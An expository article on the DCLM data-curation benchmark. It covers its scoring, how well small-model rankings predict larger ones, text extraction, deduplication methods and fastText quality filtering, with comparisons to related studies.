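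In the mixing track, participants can combine web text with any other source, such as Wikipedia, code or their own crawl. The organizers forbid only test documents and data that can't be released publicly, though they may also exclude data that doesn't meet their safety standards. The public release rule allows others to inspect and reuse the winning data, but it also shuts out anyone whose advantage comes from licensed or private text.

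Participants can process their data with any software, but to appear on the leaderboard they must use the project's scripts for every later step, from tokenizing and shuffling the text to training and testing the model. At each step, the scripts write a small file that records details such as the dataset a model was trained on. Participants submit a result by sending the file of test results to the project as a pull request, a proposed change to its public code.

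Ecosyste.ms' *DataComp for Language Models*, a directory entry that includes the README, also describes a second set of pools called DCLM-RefinedWeb. Li and colleagues had already run every step of the DCLM-Baseline pipeline on these pools except the final quality classifier, so that people with an idea for a better classifier wouldn't have to repeat the earlier work. Because these pools are not exact processed versions of the ordinary ones, the organizers rank the results separately.

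It is unclear how many outside groups submitted results, or whether anyone still maintains the leaderboard. In 2024 the README described the leaderboard as regularly updated. Ecosyste.ms listed the latest code change as 11 December 2024, but that record dates from 5 January 2025, too early to tell whether work had stopped. Li and colleagues revised the paper in April 2025.

There is clearer evidence that people use the benchmark without the leaderboard, running their own experiments with its pool or tests and publishing the scores themselves. One example from October 2024 is SIEVE, a filtering method whose results appear in *Language Model Pre-training on Datacomp-LM 400M-1x scale 1.0*, a page on Wizwand, which collects scores from papers. Another Wizwand page, *Language Model Evaluation on DCLM Core*, has scores from May 2026 for a set of new network architectures, which suggests that CORE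 has become a general measure of small models as well as datasets. But when each group trains its own versions of the baselines, small differences in training can change scores by as much as the improvements they report.

### The training recipe and the score

The recipe runs on OpenLM, an open-source training program. The model is a Transformer, like nearly all language models of the time, with a design close to Llama's. It processes 2,048 tokens at a time and uses the tokenizer from GPT-NeoX, an earlier open model. Each scale has its own settings, such as the learning rate, which participants do not change.

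Li and colleagues test the models on 53 tasks, without tuning them for conversation, and report three scores. The first is accuracy on MMLU, with five worked examples before each question. The second, CORE, averages 22 tasks chosen because they give a fairly steady signal even for small models. The third, EXTENDED, averages all 53.

A plain average of accuracies would be misleading, because guessing earns 50% on a test with two options and almost nothing on a test where the model has to write the answer. Li and colleagues therefore convert each accuracy into a centered accuracy before averaging:

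centered accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A model that gets 40% on a four-choice test has a centered accuracy of (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20, which is a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score. On a two-choice test, it would need 60% to get the same centered accuracy. A model that does worse than guessing scores below zero. Scores usually appear multiplied by 100, so 0.20 becomes 20.

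The conversion also changes how much each test counts toward the average. One percentage point of accuracy adds 2 points of centered accuracy on a two-choice test, about 1.3 on a four-choice test and 1 on a test where random guessing scores zero. A given change in accuracy, including one caused by noise, therefore moves the average most on a two-choice test.

MMLU is better known than CORE but is of little use at the smallest scale. The three 400M-1x models in Wizwand's list scored between 23.3 and 26.0 on it, and guessing scores 25. This fits what Ettinger and colleagues observed in models trained with little compute. On CORE, where guessing scores zero, the same three models scored between 16.9 and 17.9, which is low but well above chance.

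### The first ranking of existing corpora

Li and colleagues first used the recipe to compare four corpora that already existed. At 7B-1x, the models had these CORE scores:

| Corpus | CORE |
| --- | --- |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 |
| Dolma | 35.0 |
| C4 | 34.2 |

This comparison was much fairer than the ones published with the corpora, such as Weber and colleagues' test of their RedPajama model against Llama-7B. Here all four models had the same architecture and were trained on the same number of tokens.

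RefinedWeb, which did best, contains only web text. RedPajama and Dolma add books, papers, code and Wikipedia but did worse, so these sources seem to matter less than how the web pages are cleaned, at least for the skills that CORE measures. The comparison doesn't prove that curated sources are worthless, because the corpora also differ in their filters and deduplication.

All four scores lie within 2.7 points of each other, which would be about two percentage points of accuracy if every CORE task had four options. The 0.3-point gap between RedPajama and Dolma is probably small enough that a different random starting point could produce it, so I wouldn't treat their order as established.

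### Do rankings from small models hold for larger ones?

To test whether small runs predict large ones, Li and colleagues trained models at several scales on datasets made with ten curation methods. They then compared the scores at each smaller scale with those at 7B-1x using Pearson's r, which is 1 when the points on a graph lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.838 for 400M-1x, 0.956 for 1B-1x and 0.982 for 3B-1x. They took this as evidence that a curation method that is better at a small scale is also better at a larger one.

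The evidence is good, but r measures how well a straight line fits, and a participant mostly cares about the order. Suppose five datasets score 20, 22, 24, 30 and 31 with a small model, and 30, 32, 34, 41 and 40 with a large one. Here r is 0.99, yet the dataset that scores highest with the small model comes second with the large one. r can also be lower when the order is the same. If four datasets score 1, 2, 3 and 4 with the small model and 1, 2, 4 and 8 with the large one, r is only 0.96.

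Ten methods is also a small sample. A standard calculation gives 95% confidence intervals for the correlation of roughly 0.44 to 0.96 at 400M-1x (the smallest scale), 0.82 to 0.99 at 1B-1x, and 0.92 to just under 1 at 3B-1x. The true correlation at 400M-1x could therefore be quite weak.

It's possible to estimate how many pairs of datasets would change places. If the scores at the two scales jointly follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, then

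share of pairs in the same order = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This gives 82% for 400M-1x, 91% for 1B-1x and 94% for 3B-1x. Ten methods form 45 pairs, so we would expect about eight pairs in the wrong order at 400M-1x, four at 1B-1x and three at 3B-1x. The assumption is rough, but the results show that a correlation of 0.838 can still leave quite a few pairs in the wrong order.

Those mistakes should mostly involve datasets with similar scores. The paper's appendix has an example involving FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that Hugging Face selected for their educational value. FineWeb-Edu scored higher than DCLM-Baseline at 400M-1x, which uses the smallest model. But at 7B-1x, according to the README, DCLM-Baseline leads by 44.1 to 38.7, which is twice the gap between the best and worst of the four older corpora.

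In the SIEVE experiments, as Wizwand records them, the reproduced baselines at 400M-1x scored 17.61 for DCLM-Baseline and 16.85 for FineWeb-Edu, the reverse of the order that Li and colleagues found in nominally the same comparison. SIEVE scored 17.9, 0.29 points above DCLM-Baseline. Since a gap of 0.76 between two known datasets doesn't reliably reproduce, a gap of 0.29 is weak evidence that SIEVE improved the data.

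Scores differ less between datasets when the models are small, which is probably a large part of why small-model rankings don't always carry over. A gap of 5.4 points at 7B-1x shrinks to less than a point in either direction at 400M-1x, so random variation between runs can easily change the order.

Training the same model for longer seems to be less of a concern, at least over a short range. When Li and colleagues doubled the training tokens by moving from the 7B-1x scale to 7B-2x, DCLM-Baseline's lead over FineWeb-Edu grew from 5.4 to 7.0 points on CORE and from 12.0 to 13.5 points on MMLU.

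A sensible approach is to screen many ideas on small models, then compare the best ones again on larger models. One run at 7B-1x takes as much chip time as 142 runs at 400M-1x, 15 at 1B-1x or 5 at 3B-1x. The rise in r from 0.838 at 400M-1x to 0.956 at 1B-1x suggests that 1B-1x is better for choosing between ideas that perform similarly, even though each run takes about nine times as much chip time.

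Soldaini and colleagues also ran their ablations for Dolma on small models. The DCLM results suggest that their clear findings, such as the benefit of combining Gopher's rules with C4's punctuation rule, would probably hold at seven billion parameters. The DCLM results give much less support to choices based on a small difference between two curves.

### Do the training settings change which dataset wins?

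A fixed training recipe may work better on text similar to the dataset researchers used to tune it. If so, a dataset's score would partly reflect how well it suits the recipe.

Li and colleagues tested this at 1B-1x by varying the learning rate and the weight decay, which shrinks the model's parameters slightly at every update so that none of them grows too large. The datasets kept largely the same order across the different combinations, and broadly the same order when the comparison was repeated with different network architectures. This is reassuring for datasets that are far apart in score, but it doesn't tell us much about close ones, which can change places just because the random seed is different.

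The settings had a much larger effect on the scores themselves. At 7B-1x, a model trained on one filtered dataset scored 29.2 on MMLU with the original settings and 38.3 with better ones, a rise from about 6 to 18 in centered accuracy. The CORE score rose from 41.0 to 44.1. That 3.1-point gain is larger than the 2.7-point gap between C4 and RefinedWeb, so better settings could easily be mistaken for better data in a comparison that doesn't hold the settings fixed.

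Better settings alone gave about two thirds to three quarters of the benefit of doubling the training tokens, and took no additional compute. Going from 138 to 276 billion tokens raised the DCLM-Baseline model's score from 38.3 to 50.8 on MMLU and from 44.1 to 48.9 on CORE.

MMLU scores may have moved so much because these models were just beginning to handle the benchmark's multiple-choice format. If so, MMLU exaggerates differences between datasets for models in this size range and hides them for smaller ones.

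Li and colleagues found that the gains from better training settings and from better filtering roughly add up. A data curation contest needs this because developers who borrow a winning dataset will train on it with their own settings. But the gains add up only when both datasets are trained with the same settings. The README gives FineWeb-Edu an MMLU score of 26.3 at 7B-1x. The filtered dataset beats that score by 12.0 points with the better settings and by 2.9 with the original ones.

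### What later work found about small runs

Magnusson and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested the same question on a larger set of datasets. They prepared 25 corpora that differed in sources, deduplication and filtering, and trained models of several sizes on each one. They then measured how often the better of two corpora at a small model size was also better at one billion parameters. This share, which they call decision accuracy, directly measures what r only approximates.

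Ranking the corpora with models of 150 million parameters put about 80% of pairs in the right order. This is close to the 82% that the formula above gives for DCLM's smallest scale, although the model sizes differ and the match may be a coincidence. Twenty-five corpora form 300 pairs, so about 60 would be in the wrong order, compared with about 150 if the order were random.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight methods that fit a curve to the results from several small model sizes and extrapolate it to the large one. With the same compute, none did better than ranking the corpora at a single small size. Although the curves use more information, each additional point requires another training run, and a participant could use that compute to train one larger model instead.

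The scoring method made more difference. Accuracy records only whether the model picks the right answer, so it shows no progress while a small model is getting closer to picking it. The probability that the model assigns to the right answer changes smoothly. With measures of this kind, some benchmarks became predictable using 0.01% of the compute needed for the target models. DCLM's CORE consists mostly of accuracies, so scoring its smallest models by probability might have ranked them more reliably.

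Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, examined why some benchmarks are better than others for this purpose. Using 30 benchmarks and 375 models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters, they measured signal, meaning how well a benchmark separates better models from worse ones, and noise, meaning how much a model's score varies between training steps. Benchmarks with more signal relative to their noise led to more reliable decisions from small models. Averaging the scores of several checkpoints (copies of the model saved late in training) reduced the noise, and so did replacing accuracy with a measure based on probability. Neither method needs additional training.

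Other work suggests that the actual scores of large models are harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed published results on how a model's accuracy on particular tasks improves as its loss falls. The relationship was close to the expected straight line for only 39% of the tasks, and seemingly harmless changes in the setup could alter the trend completely. A developer can often tell from small runs which of two datasets is better, even without being able to predict how well the large model will score.

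Ai2's accurate forecast for its largest Olmicro model is more encouraging. But that model has only 2.7 billion parameters, and a good forecast for one family of models doesn't show that two datasets would keep the same ranking as models grow. The direct tests of whether rankings hold also stop at modest sizes, one billion parameters for DataDecide and seven billion for DCLM.

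## How much do text extraction and deduplication matter?

Because the training recipe was fixed, Li and colleagues could test the steps of a curation pipeline one at a time. Text extraction, which turns web pages into plain text, and deduplication, which removes copies, both come before any quality classifier.

### Three ways to get text out of a web page

Li and colleagues compared Common Crawl's ready-made WET text with text extracted from the raw HTML by trafilatura, which the Falcon team had used for RefinedWeb, and by resiliparse, which uses simpler rules and runs much faster. They applied RefinedWeb's heuristic filters to all three versions and trained a model on each at the 1B-1x scale. They measured page length and extraction speed on a separate sample of about 900,000 pages.

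| Extractor | CORE | EXTENDED (all 53 tasks) | Tokens per page | Raw data processed per second per processor core |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| resiliparse | 24.1 | 13.4 | 1,329 | 4.55 MB |
| trafilatura | 24.5 | 12.5 | 1,179 | 0.56 MB |
| WET files | 20.7 | 12.2 | 2,824 | already extracted |

WET pages are more than twice as long as the versions extracted by the other two programs. In one of the paper's examples, a Stack Exchange question about when to use a dash, the WET version includes a cookie notice, sign-up links, the names of dozens of sister sites and a list of unrelated questions. The other two programs dropped nearly all of this. Because the number of training tokens is fixed, a model trained on WET text uses a good part of them on menus and similar boilerplate.

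The paper reports a gain of at least 2.5 CORE points over WET files, but its scores show gains of 3.4 and 3.8. C4, RedPajama and Dolma all used WET text, so the extractor alone could account for RefinedWeb's lead of 1.6 to 2.7 points over them, although that comparison used a larger model. On the full set of 53 tasks, trafilatura is only 0.3 points ahead of WET.

Other groups also found WET text worse. For *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on WET and trafilatura text with almost no other filtering, and the trafilatura text gave clearly better results. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which uses a different set of tests, WET text scored 40.6, while text from three extraction programs scored between 44.0 and 44.7.

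The choice between the extraction programs matters much less. Li and colleagues picked resiliparse for its speed. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) trained three models on each program's text at 1B-1x in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, a follow-up with the same first author as DCLM. On an updated version of CORE, resiliparse averaged 28.3 with a standard deviation of 0.7, and trafilatura averaged 28.6 with a standard deviation of 1.0, so the 0.4-point gap in the original test looks like noise. These standard deviations also give a rough margin of error for DCLM's other experiments at this scale, most of which are single runs.

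Programs with equal scores can still keep different pages. Li, Gardner and colleagues ran the rest of the DCLM-Baseline pipeline on text from resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText, an older program that looks for passages of ordinary sentences. Only 39% of the surviving pages survived with more than one program. The later filters run on the extracted text, so a page can pass with one program and fail with another. Pooling the surviving pages yielded up to 71% more tokens at about the same CORE score.

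The extra text helped most when there was little text to begin with. In one test, a model trained on a small resiliparse dataset repeated 15 times scored 30.8. A model trained for equally long on a pooled dataset from the same pages, repeated about nine times, scored 33.5.

Standard benchmarks are also a poor measure of how well a model reads tables. When pages with data tables made up a fifth of the training text, models trained on text extracted with resiliparse answered 11.9% of questions about Wikipedia tables correctly, compared with 3.7% for trafilatura and 1.6% for jusText, which usually deletes tables.

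Better extractors may still be possible. *AICC* (2025) describes a small language model that decides which parts of a page to keep. The resulting corpus scored 1.08 points higher than one made with trafilatura and the same filtering, which is a modest gain if scores vary between training runs as much as DCLM's did.

### How MinHash finds near copies

Exact copies are easy to find. It's harder to find the same press release on two sites with different headers and dates.

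MinHash first cuts each document into overlapping runs of words, called shingles. The notices "the market opens at nine on Sunday" and "the market opens at ten on Sunday" each have six two-word shingles and share four: "the market", "market opens", "opens at" and "on Sunday". Their similarity s is the number of shared shingles divided by the number of different shingles in the two notices combined, which is 4/8 = 0.5.

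A hash function then assigns each shingle a random-looking number, always the same one for the same shingle, and the program keeps only the smallest number in each document. The two notices get the same minimum if the smallest of the eight numbers belongs to a shingle they share, such as "market opens", but not if it belongs to one like "at ten", which appears only in the second notice. Each of the eight shingles is equally likely to have the smallest number, and four are shared, so the minimums match with probability 4/8, which is s.

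Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a signature. Penedo and colleagues used five-word shingles and 112 hash functions. To avoid comparing every pair of signatures, their program splits each one into 14 buckets of eight numbers and looks for documents with an identical bucket, a step known as banding. All eight numbers in a bucket match with probability s^8, so the chance that at least one bucket matches is

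P = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

This gives 5% for the two notices, where s is 0.5. It gives 56% when s is 0.7, 77% when s is 0.75 and 98.8% when s is 0.85. More hash functions make the cut-off sharper but take more compute. The Falcon team used 9,000 for RefinedWeb, and Li and colleagues got almost the same curve with 1,395.

The program then groups matching documents into clusters and keeps one from each. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C don't match.

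### How a Bloom filter finds them

Dolma's Bloom filter caught only exact copies. Li and colleagues adapted the method to find near copies too.

A small version of the filter might have ten bits, all zero, and two hash functions. The first phrase maps to positions 2 and 7, so the program sets both bits to one. The second maps to 4 and 7. Position 4 is still zero, so the phrase must be new, and the program sets that bit to one. A third phrase maps to 2 and 4. Both bits are already one, so the program treats the phrase as a repeat, although it has not appeared before.

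A longer row makes these mistakes rarer. With n phrases, m bits and k hash functions, the error rate is

ε = (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

and the best k is −ln ε / ln 2. For an error rate of 1%, that means about seven hash functions and 9.6 bits per phrase, or roughly 1.1 TB of memory for a trillion tokens. Li and colleagues calculate that avoiding errors altogether would take 6.5 TB.

Their program checks every run of 13 tokens in a paragraph against the filter. If more than 80% of the runs are already in the filter, it deletes the paragraph. Otherwise, it adds the new runs to the filter. It deletes the whole document if more than 80% of the document's runs were already in the filter. For example, a paragraph of 32 tokens contains 20 runs, so the program deletes it if the filter already holds 17 of them. If the filter holds only 12, the program keeps the paragraph and adds the other eight runs. An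 error rate of 1% does little harm because it would take many errors at once to push a paragraph over the limit.

The deduplication program leaves paragraphs shorter than 13 tokens alone. When Li and colleagues lowered this limit to five tokens, the MMLU score at 7B-2x fell from 44.3 to 32.5, while CORE fell by less than a point. The two runs also divided the data differently, so the limit may not explain the whole gap. At 7B-1x, where both runs divided the data the same way, the lower limit reduced MMLU by 2.4 points. With a low limit, the program deletes short lines that many pages share, such as "1 stick of butter" in a recipe, and multiple-choice questions contain many short lines.

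### What deduplication gained

At 1B-1x, Li and colleagues started from 76 billion tokens of filtered text and compared eight combinations of deduplication methods. Without deduplication, the model scored 24.7 on CORE. The Bloom filter scored 26.8, as did the full older pipeline of exact matching, MinHash and suffix arrays (sorted lists that reveal long repeated passages). MinHash alone scored 25.6. All eight combinations beat the undeduplicated text, so the benefit is probably real, but most of the differences between methods are within the noise. For example, exact matching followed by MinHash scored 25.0, lower than either step on its own.

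At the 7B-2x scale, the Bloom filter scored 45.3 and MinHash with suffix arrays scored 45.5. Their MMLU scores were 44.3 and 44.4. Li and colleagues chose the Bloom filter for DCLM-Baseline because it was easier to run on very large datasets.

The 70 TB of text still had to be split into 100 shards, each deduplicated separately. Splitting leaves more copies behind, just as DCLM's smaller pools contain proportionally fewer duplicates. Deduplication removed 29% of the tokens from a pool of 114 billion and 46% from a pool of 569 billion. If copies land in 100 shards at random and each shard keeps one, a page with ten copies keeps nine or ten of them on average, a page with 100 copies keeps about 63, and a page with 10,000 copies keeps 100. Sharded deduplication therefore removes most copies of text that appears thousands of times, but few copies of text that appears ten times.

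Li and colleagues then measured the remaining near-duplicates by running MinHash over all of DCLM-Baseline at once, which would have removed 85% of its 3.2 billion documents. The same test would have removed 45% of their reproduction of RefinedWeb, which they had deduplicated in 16 shards, and 36% of the first version of Dolma, not counting about 600 million empty documents. It would have removed almost nothing from the official RefinedWeb release.

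Sharding is probably the main reason for the 85%, but the two methods also differ in what they count as a copy. Suppose someone copies a long article and changes one word in every 50. About a quarter of the copy's 13-token runs are new, so the Bloom filter keeps it. Nine tenths of its five-word shingles are unchanged, which makes s about 0.82, and with this test's settings MinHash would catch the copy about 92% of the time.

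DCLM-Baseline nevertheless produced better models than the other open datasets Li and colleagues tried. They suggest that either duplicates do harm only in large amounts or deduplicating everything at once throws away many good documents, but they tested neither explanation.

### What happened when FineWeb removed every copy

Experiments for FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token corpus that Hugging Face built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, support the second explanation. After extraction and basic filtering, Penedo and colleagues had about 36 trillion tokens. Deduplicating all the snapshots together with MinHash cut this to 4 trillion, but models trained on 350 billion of those tokens performed only slightly better than models trained on the undeduplicated text, and far worse than models trained on RefinedWeb. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on this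 text performed as well as those trained on RefinedWeb.

FineWeb used a snapshot from late 2013 to investigate why global deduplication had helped so little. The newest snapshots had been processed first, so deduplication had removed about 90% of this one. FineWeb trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that remained and another on the removed text, after deduplicating that text on its own. The model trained on the removed text performed better. The remaining text contained more ads, keyword lists and badly formatted pages, probably because good pages stay online for years and are crawled repeatedly, while spam disappears. Keeping one copy of everything gives a page that stayed online for ten years the same weight as a spam page that was up for a month.

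Penedo and colleagues also tried gentler ways of removing copies across snapshots, such as keeping one page per web address, as Dolma did. All of them scored worse than deduplicating each snapshot separately.

Penedo and colleagues also compared the two versions of the 2013 snapshot on more than 50 statistics to find rules that separate good text from bad. One of these rules, a milder form of C4's punctuation rule, drops a document if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. It removed 10% of tokens, while the original removed 30%. Together with two other new rules and most of C4's, it brought FineWeb down to 15 trillion tokens. FineWeb beat RefinedWeb, C4 and Dolma on the team's average of eight benchmarks, and its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, did better still.

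However, global deduplication doesn't always hurt. RefinedWeb has almost no near copies left and still came first among the four older corpora. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports tests in languages other than English, comparing models trained on 350 billion tokens of data from before and after global deduplication. Deduplication generally improved scores, though the gains varied widely by language.

Some developers now remove all copies and then repeat some documents. According to *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, the TxT360 corpus's developers removed 80% of their text by deduplicating 99 snapshots together, then repeated documents in proportion to how often they had been copied. *K2-V2* (2025) says the main advantage is that the developer, rather than the crawler, controls how often a document appears.

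### Are a few copies really harmless?

Short training runs are a poor test of deduplication, as Penedo and colleagues point out. If MinHash would remove 85% of DCLM-Baseline, the dataset contains six or seven near copies of the average page. But a 7B-2x run trains on only 7% of the dataset, so such a page usually appears once or not at all. The final DCLM model trained on far more, about 2.5 trillion tokens, and many pages would have appeared around four times. It performed well, but Li and colleagues did not train a fully deduplicated counterpart for comparison.

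A larger and more recent test has the same problem. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 30-billion-parameter models on 295 billion tokens from an expanded, 6.28-trillion-token version of FineWeb-Edu. Global MinHash cut the corpus to 1.01 trillion tokens, and the average score fell from 51.9 to 51.5. Removing repeated passages within the remaining documents raised the score to 52.8 with suffix arrays, and to 52.9 with a method that keeps more copies of short or rare passages than of long or common ones. Keeping exactly one copy of every passage gave 52.1.

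In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a tenth of the training tokens always drawn from repeated documents. They varied how many documents were repeated and how often each appeared. A moderate number of copies did the most damage. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was about 155 copies, which raised the loss as much as cutting the training compute by a third. Repeating a tiny set of documents thousands of times generally did less harm.

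This fits the first explanation only for small models. The most harmful number of copies fell from about 1,400 at 34 million parameters to 155 at 344 million. Extending the trend to DCLM's 6.9 billion gives about eight, which is close to the average in DCLM-Baseline. That extrapolation goes 20 times beyond the largest model tested, and Chudnovsky and colleagues warn that the trend must break down for very large models. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that copies which did no visible harm at DCLM's scales would be harmless in a longer run.

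### How these effects compare with the quality filter

| Change | Scale | CORE before | CORE after | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WET files to resiliparse | 1B-1x | 20.7 | 24.1 | 3.4 |
| No deduplication to Bloom filter | 1B-1x | 24.7 | 26.8 | 2.1 |
| No quality classifier to fastText | 1B-1x | 27.5 | 30.2 | 2.7 |
| resiliparse to trafilatura | 1B-1x | 24.1 | 24.5 | 0.4 |
| Bloom filter to MinHash with suffix arrays | 7B-2x | 45.3 | 45.5 | 0.2 |
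| Worst to best training examples for the classifier | 7B-1x | 34.7 | 41.0 | 6.3 |

In the small models, skipping extraction or deduplication hurt performance about as much as skipping the quality classifier. The classifier helped more at 7B-1x with the better training settings, adding 4.4 points on CORE and 12.8 on MMLU. Li and colleagues did not repeat the WET comparison at that size, so the extractor's effect may also be larger there.

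The choice of method matters less for extraction and deduplication than for filtering. Any common extraction program gets nearly all of the available gain on CORE, as do several deduplication methods, but a badly chosen filtering classifier can be worse than none. A team with enough compute for only a few ablations should use most of them to test filters, and test extractors mainly if it needs a model that can read tables or is running out of text.

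## Why did a simple text classifier beat the other quality filters?

For DCLM's quality filter, Li and colleagues tried seven ways of selecting the best part of a web corpus they had already cleaned with heuristic rules and deduplicated. FastText, the tool that Ai2 added to Dolma 1.7, worked best, though it uses almost no information about word order. The text it selected from DCLM-Pool became DCLM-Baseline.

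### How fastText scores a page

A fastText classifier stores a vector (a list of numbers) for every word in its vocabulary. To score a page, it looks up the vector of each word and averages them, which gives one vector h for the whole page. It then multiplies h by two sets of weights, u_good for the class of good text and u_web for ordinary web text, and turns the two results into probabilities that add up to one. The page's score is the probability of the "good" class:

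p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_good − u_web)·h))

Because h is an average over words, so is the exponent. Each word contributes a fixed number, w = (u_good − u_web)·v, where v is its vector, and the page's score depends only on the mean of these numbers. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) shows more generally that a classifier for N classes never needs word vectors longer than N numbers, and that a small modification reduces this to N − 1. So with two classes, one number per word is enough. A page whose numbers average 1 scores 0.73, and a page whose numbers average −2 scores 0.12.

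A classifier of this kind would give a page the same score if its words were shuffled. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016), the original fastText paper, recovers some of the word order by adding vectors for short runs of words. There are so many pairs of adjacent words, called bigrams, that fastText uses a hash function to assign them to 10 million slots. Bigrams in the same slot share a vector.

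Li and colleagues found that adding bigrams raised CORE from 40.0 to 41.0 and MMLU from 28.3 to 29.2 at 7B-1x, but lowered the average over all 53 tasks from 22.1 to 21.4. CORE scores also varied by about one point between repeated runs at 1B-1x, so the evidence that bigrams help is weak.

### What the classifier learned from

The training set had 400,000 documents, half positive and half negative. Li and colleagues sampled 100,000 of the positive examples from the OpenHermes 2.5 instructions and took the rest from the Reddit forum r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5). Each ELI5 example joined a question to its highest-scoring answer. They used only questions with at least three comments and a best answer scoring five or more.

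Li and colleagues drew the negative half of the training data at random from web pages in an earlier version of their RefinedWeb reproduction. Many of these pages must have been good, so the classifier learned to distinguish the positive examples from an average page, not good text from bad. They suspect that extracting the negatives with trafilatura helped, because it removes more boilerplate than resiliparse does. Otherwise the classifier might have relied on menus and copyright notices instead of the main text.

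They then scored every page in the pool and kept the top 10%. The positive examples themselves did not go into the corpus.

### The other six filters

Two of the rival filters don't measure how well a page is written. PageRank rates a website by how many other sites link to it and how important those sites are. Li and colleagues used ratings from Common Crawl's map of links between sites to divide the pages into fifths. A model trained on the top fifth scored 26.1 on CORE, the lowest of the five, while one trained on a random sample from all of them scored 27.8. Semantic deduplication converts each page into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. It then removes pages that are similar in meaning to others, even if the wording differs, and this discarded a quarter of the text.

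Another filter was a linear classifier that used embeddings from BGE, a pretrained model, instead of fastText's averaged word vectors. For AskLLM, Li and colleagues showed the first 1,024 tokens of each page to a language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and asked whether the page was suitable for pretraining. The page's score was the probability the model gave to "yes".

The last two filters used a small, 154-million-parameter model that the team had trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. Perplexity filtering keeps the pages that this model predicts best. The top-k logits filter measures how confident the model is that each word is among the k most reasonable choices.

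At 1B-1x, the models trained on the selected text scored:

| Filter | CORE | Difference from no filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| fastText | 30.2 | +2.7 |
| Top-k logits | 29.2 | +1.7 |
| Perplexity | 29.0 | +1.5 |
| AskLLM | 28.6 | +1.1 |
| No model-based filter | 27.5 | – |
| Classifier on embeddings | 27.2 | −0.3 |
| Semantic deduplication | 27.1 | −0.4 |
| PageRank, top fifth | 26.1 | −1.4 |

As with the bigrams, a one-point gap between two single runs could easily be chance. fastText's advantage over no filter is fairly certain, especially since Li and colleagues found it again at 7B-1x, but its advantage over the two filters just below it is much less so.

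A smaller experiment ranked the filters differently. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), which proposes a word-frequency filter, tested several methods on a 6-billion-token sample of Dolma. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, perplexity filtering averaged 8.2 on a chance-corrected scale like CORE's, and fastText averaged 7.1. With a 137-million-parameter model, fastText was ahead by 0.1. The experiment kept half of the text, whereas DCLM kept a tenth, and its perplexity filter also dropped the pages that were easiest to predict, which are often repetitive. The models were barely trained, so this is weak evidence against DCLM's ranking, but it suggests that the ranking depends on the setup.

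Perplexity filtering took 216 GPU hours, including training the small model, while fastText took 3.6 hours. A developer with trillions of tokens to score would have a good reason to choose fastText even if the two selected equally good text.

### Why the examples mattered more than the method

The comparison above is not purely between types of filter, because fastText used positive examples that had beaten several alternatives. Li and colleagues also trained fastText classifiers on more conventional ones. These were Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 (web pages that Reddit users had linked to), and a mixture of the two with books that approximates what OpenAI used to filter web text for GPT-3. At 7B-1x, the results were:

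| Positive examples | Share of documents kept | CORE | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| No classifier | 100% | 38.3 | 25.4 |
| GPT-3-style mixture | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |

All of these runs used the original, lower learning rate. The three conventional choices all did worse on CORE than no classifier. Changing only the classifier's positive examples moved the score from 3.6 points below that of the unfiltered text to 2.7 points above it. Changing the type of filter moved the score from 1.4 points below to 2.7 above, but those runs used smaller models, where gaps between datasets tend to be narrower.

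Nearly all of the benefit came from strict filtering. Keeping the top 20% was only 0.4 points better than keeping everything, while tightening the cut-off to 15% and then to 10% added a little over one point each time. Li and colleagues did not report a stricter cut-off in this test, so 10% may not be the best choice even at this scale. They used the top 7% for part of the last stage of training their final model.

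The MMLU column adds little, since only the top row is clearly above guessing.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi et al., 2025) independently supports the choice of OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 as examples. It ranked web pages by how close their embeddings were to chosen examples, then trained a fastText classifier to predict the ranking. Unfiltered text scored 56.0 on the paper's own average of ten benchmarks. Targeting OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 raised this to 60.2, while targeting Wikipedia gave 55.9 and GitHub 52.3. OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 therefore did well with two quite different methods, and Wikipedia did badly with both.

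This also makes it unlikely that embeddings caused the poor result of DCLM's embedding classifier. Mizrahi and colleagues found that a more accurate classifier is not necessarily a better filter. Their fastText classifier correctly predicted whether a page belonged to the top tenth 75.4% of the time, and the text it selected gave a score of 62.2. A language model with 302 million parameters was right 82.4% of the time, but its selection scored 61.6. Another fastText classifier, which they trained only to tell benchmark questions from web pages, was right 99.5% of the time, but its selection scored 59.7. Telling a multiple-choice question from a web page is so easy that the classifier may learn nothing that helps it rank web pages.

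One likely reason that instructions and plain-language answers were better examples than an encyclopedia is that they more closely resemble the tests in CORE, most of which pose questions, many of them about everyday situations. As Mizrahi and colleagues point out, Li and colleagues also chose these examples by comparing candidates' benchmark scores. The winning set was therefore bound to suit the benchmarks to some extent, and part of its lead over the runners-up is probably luck.

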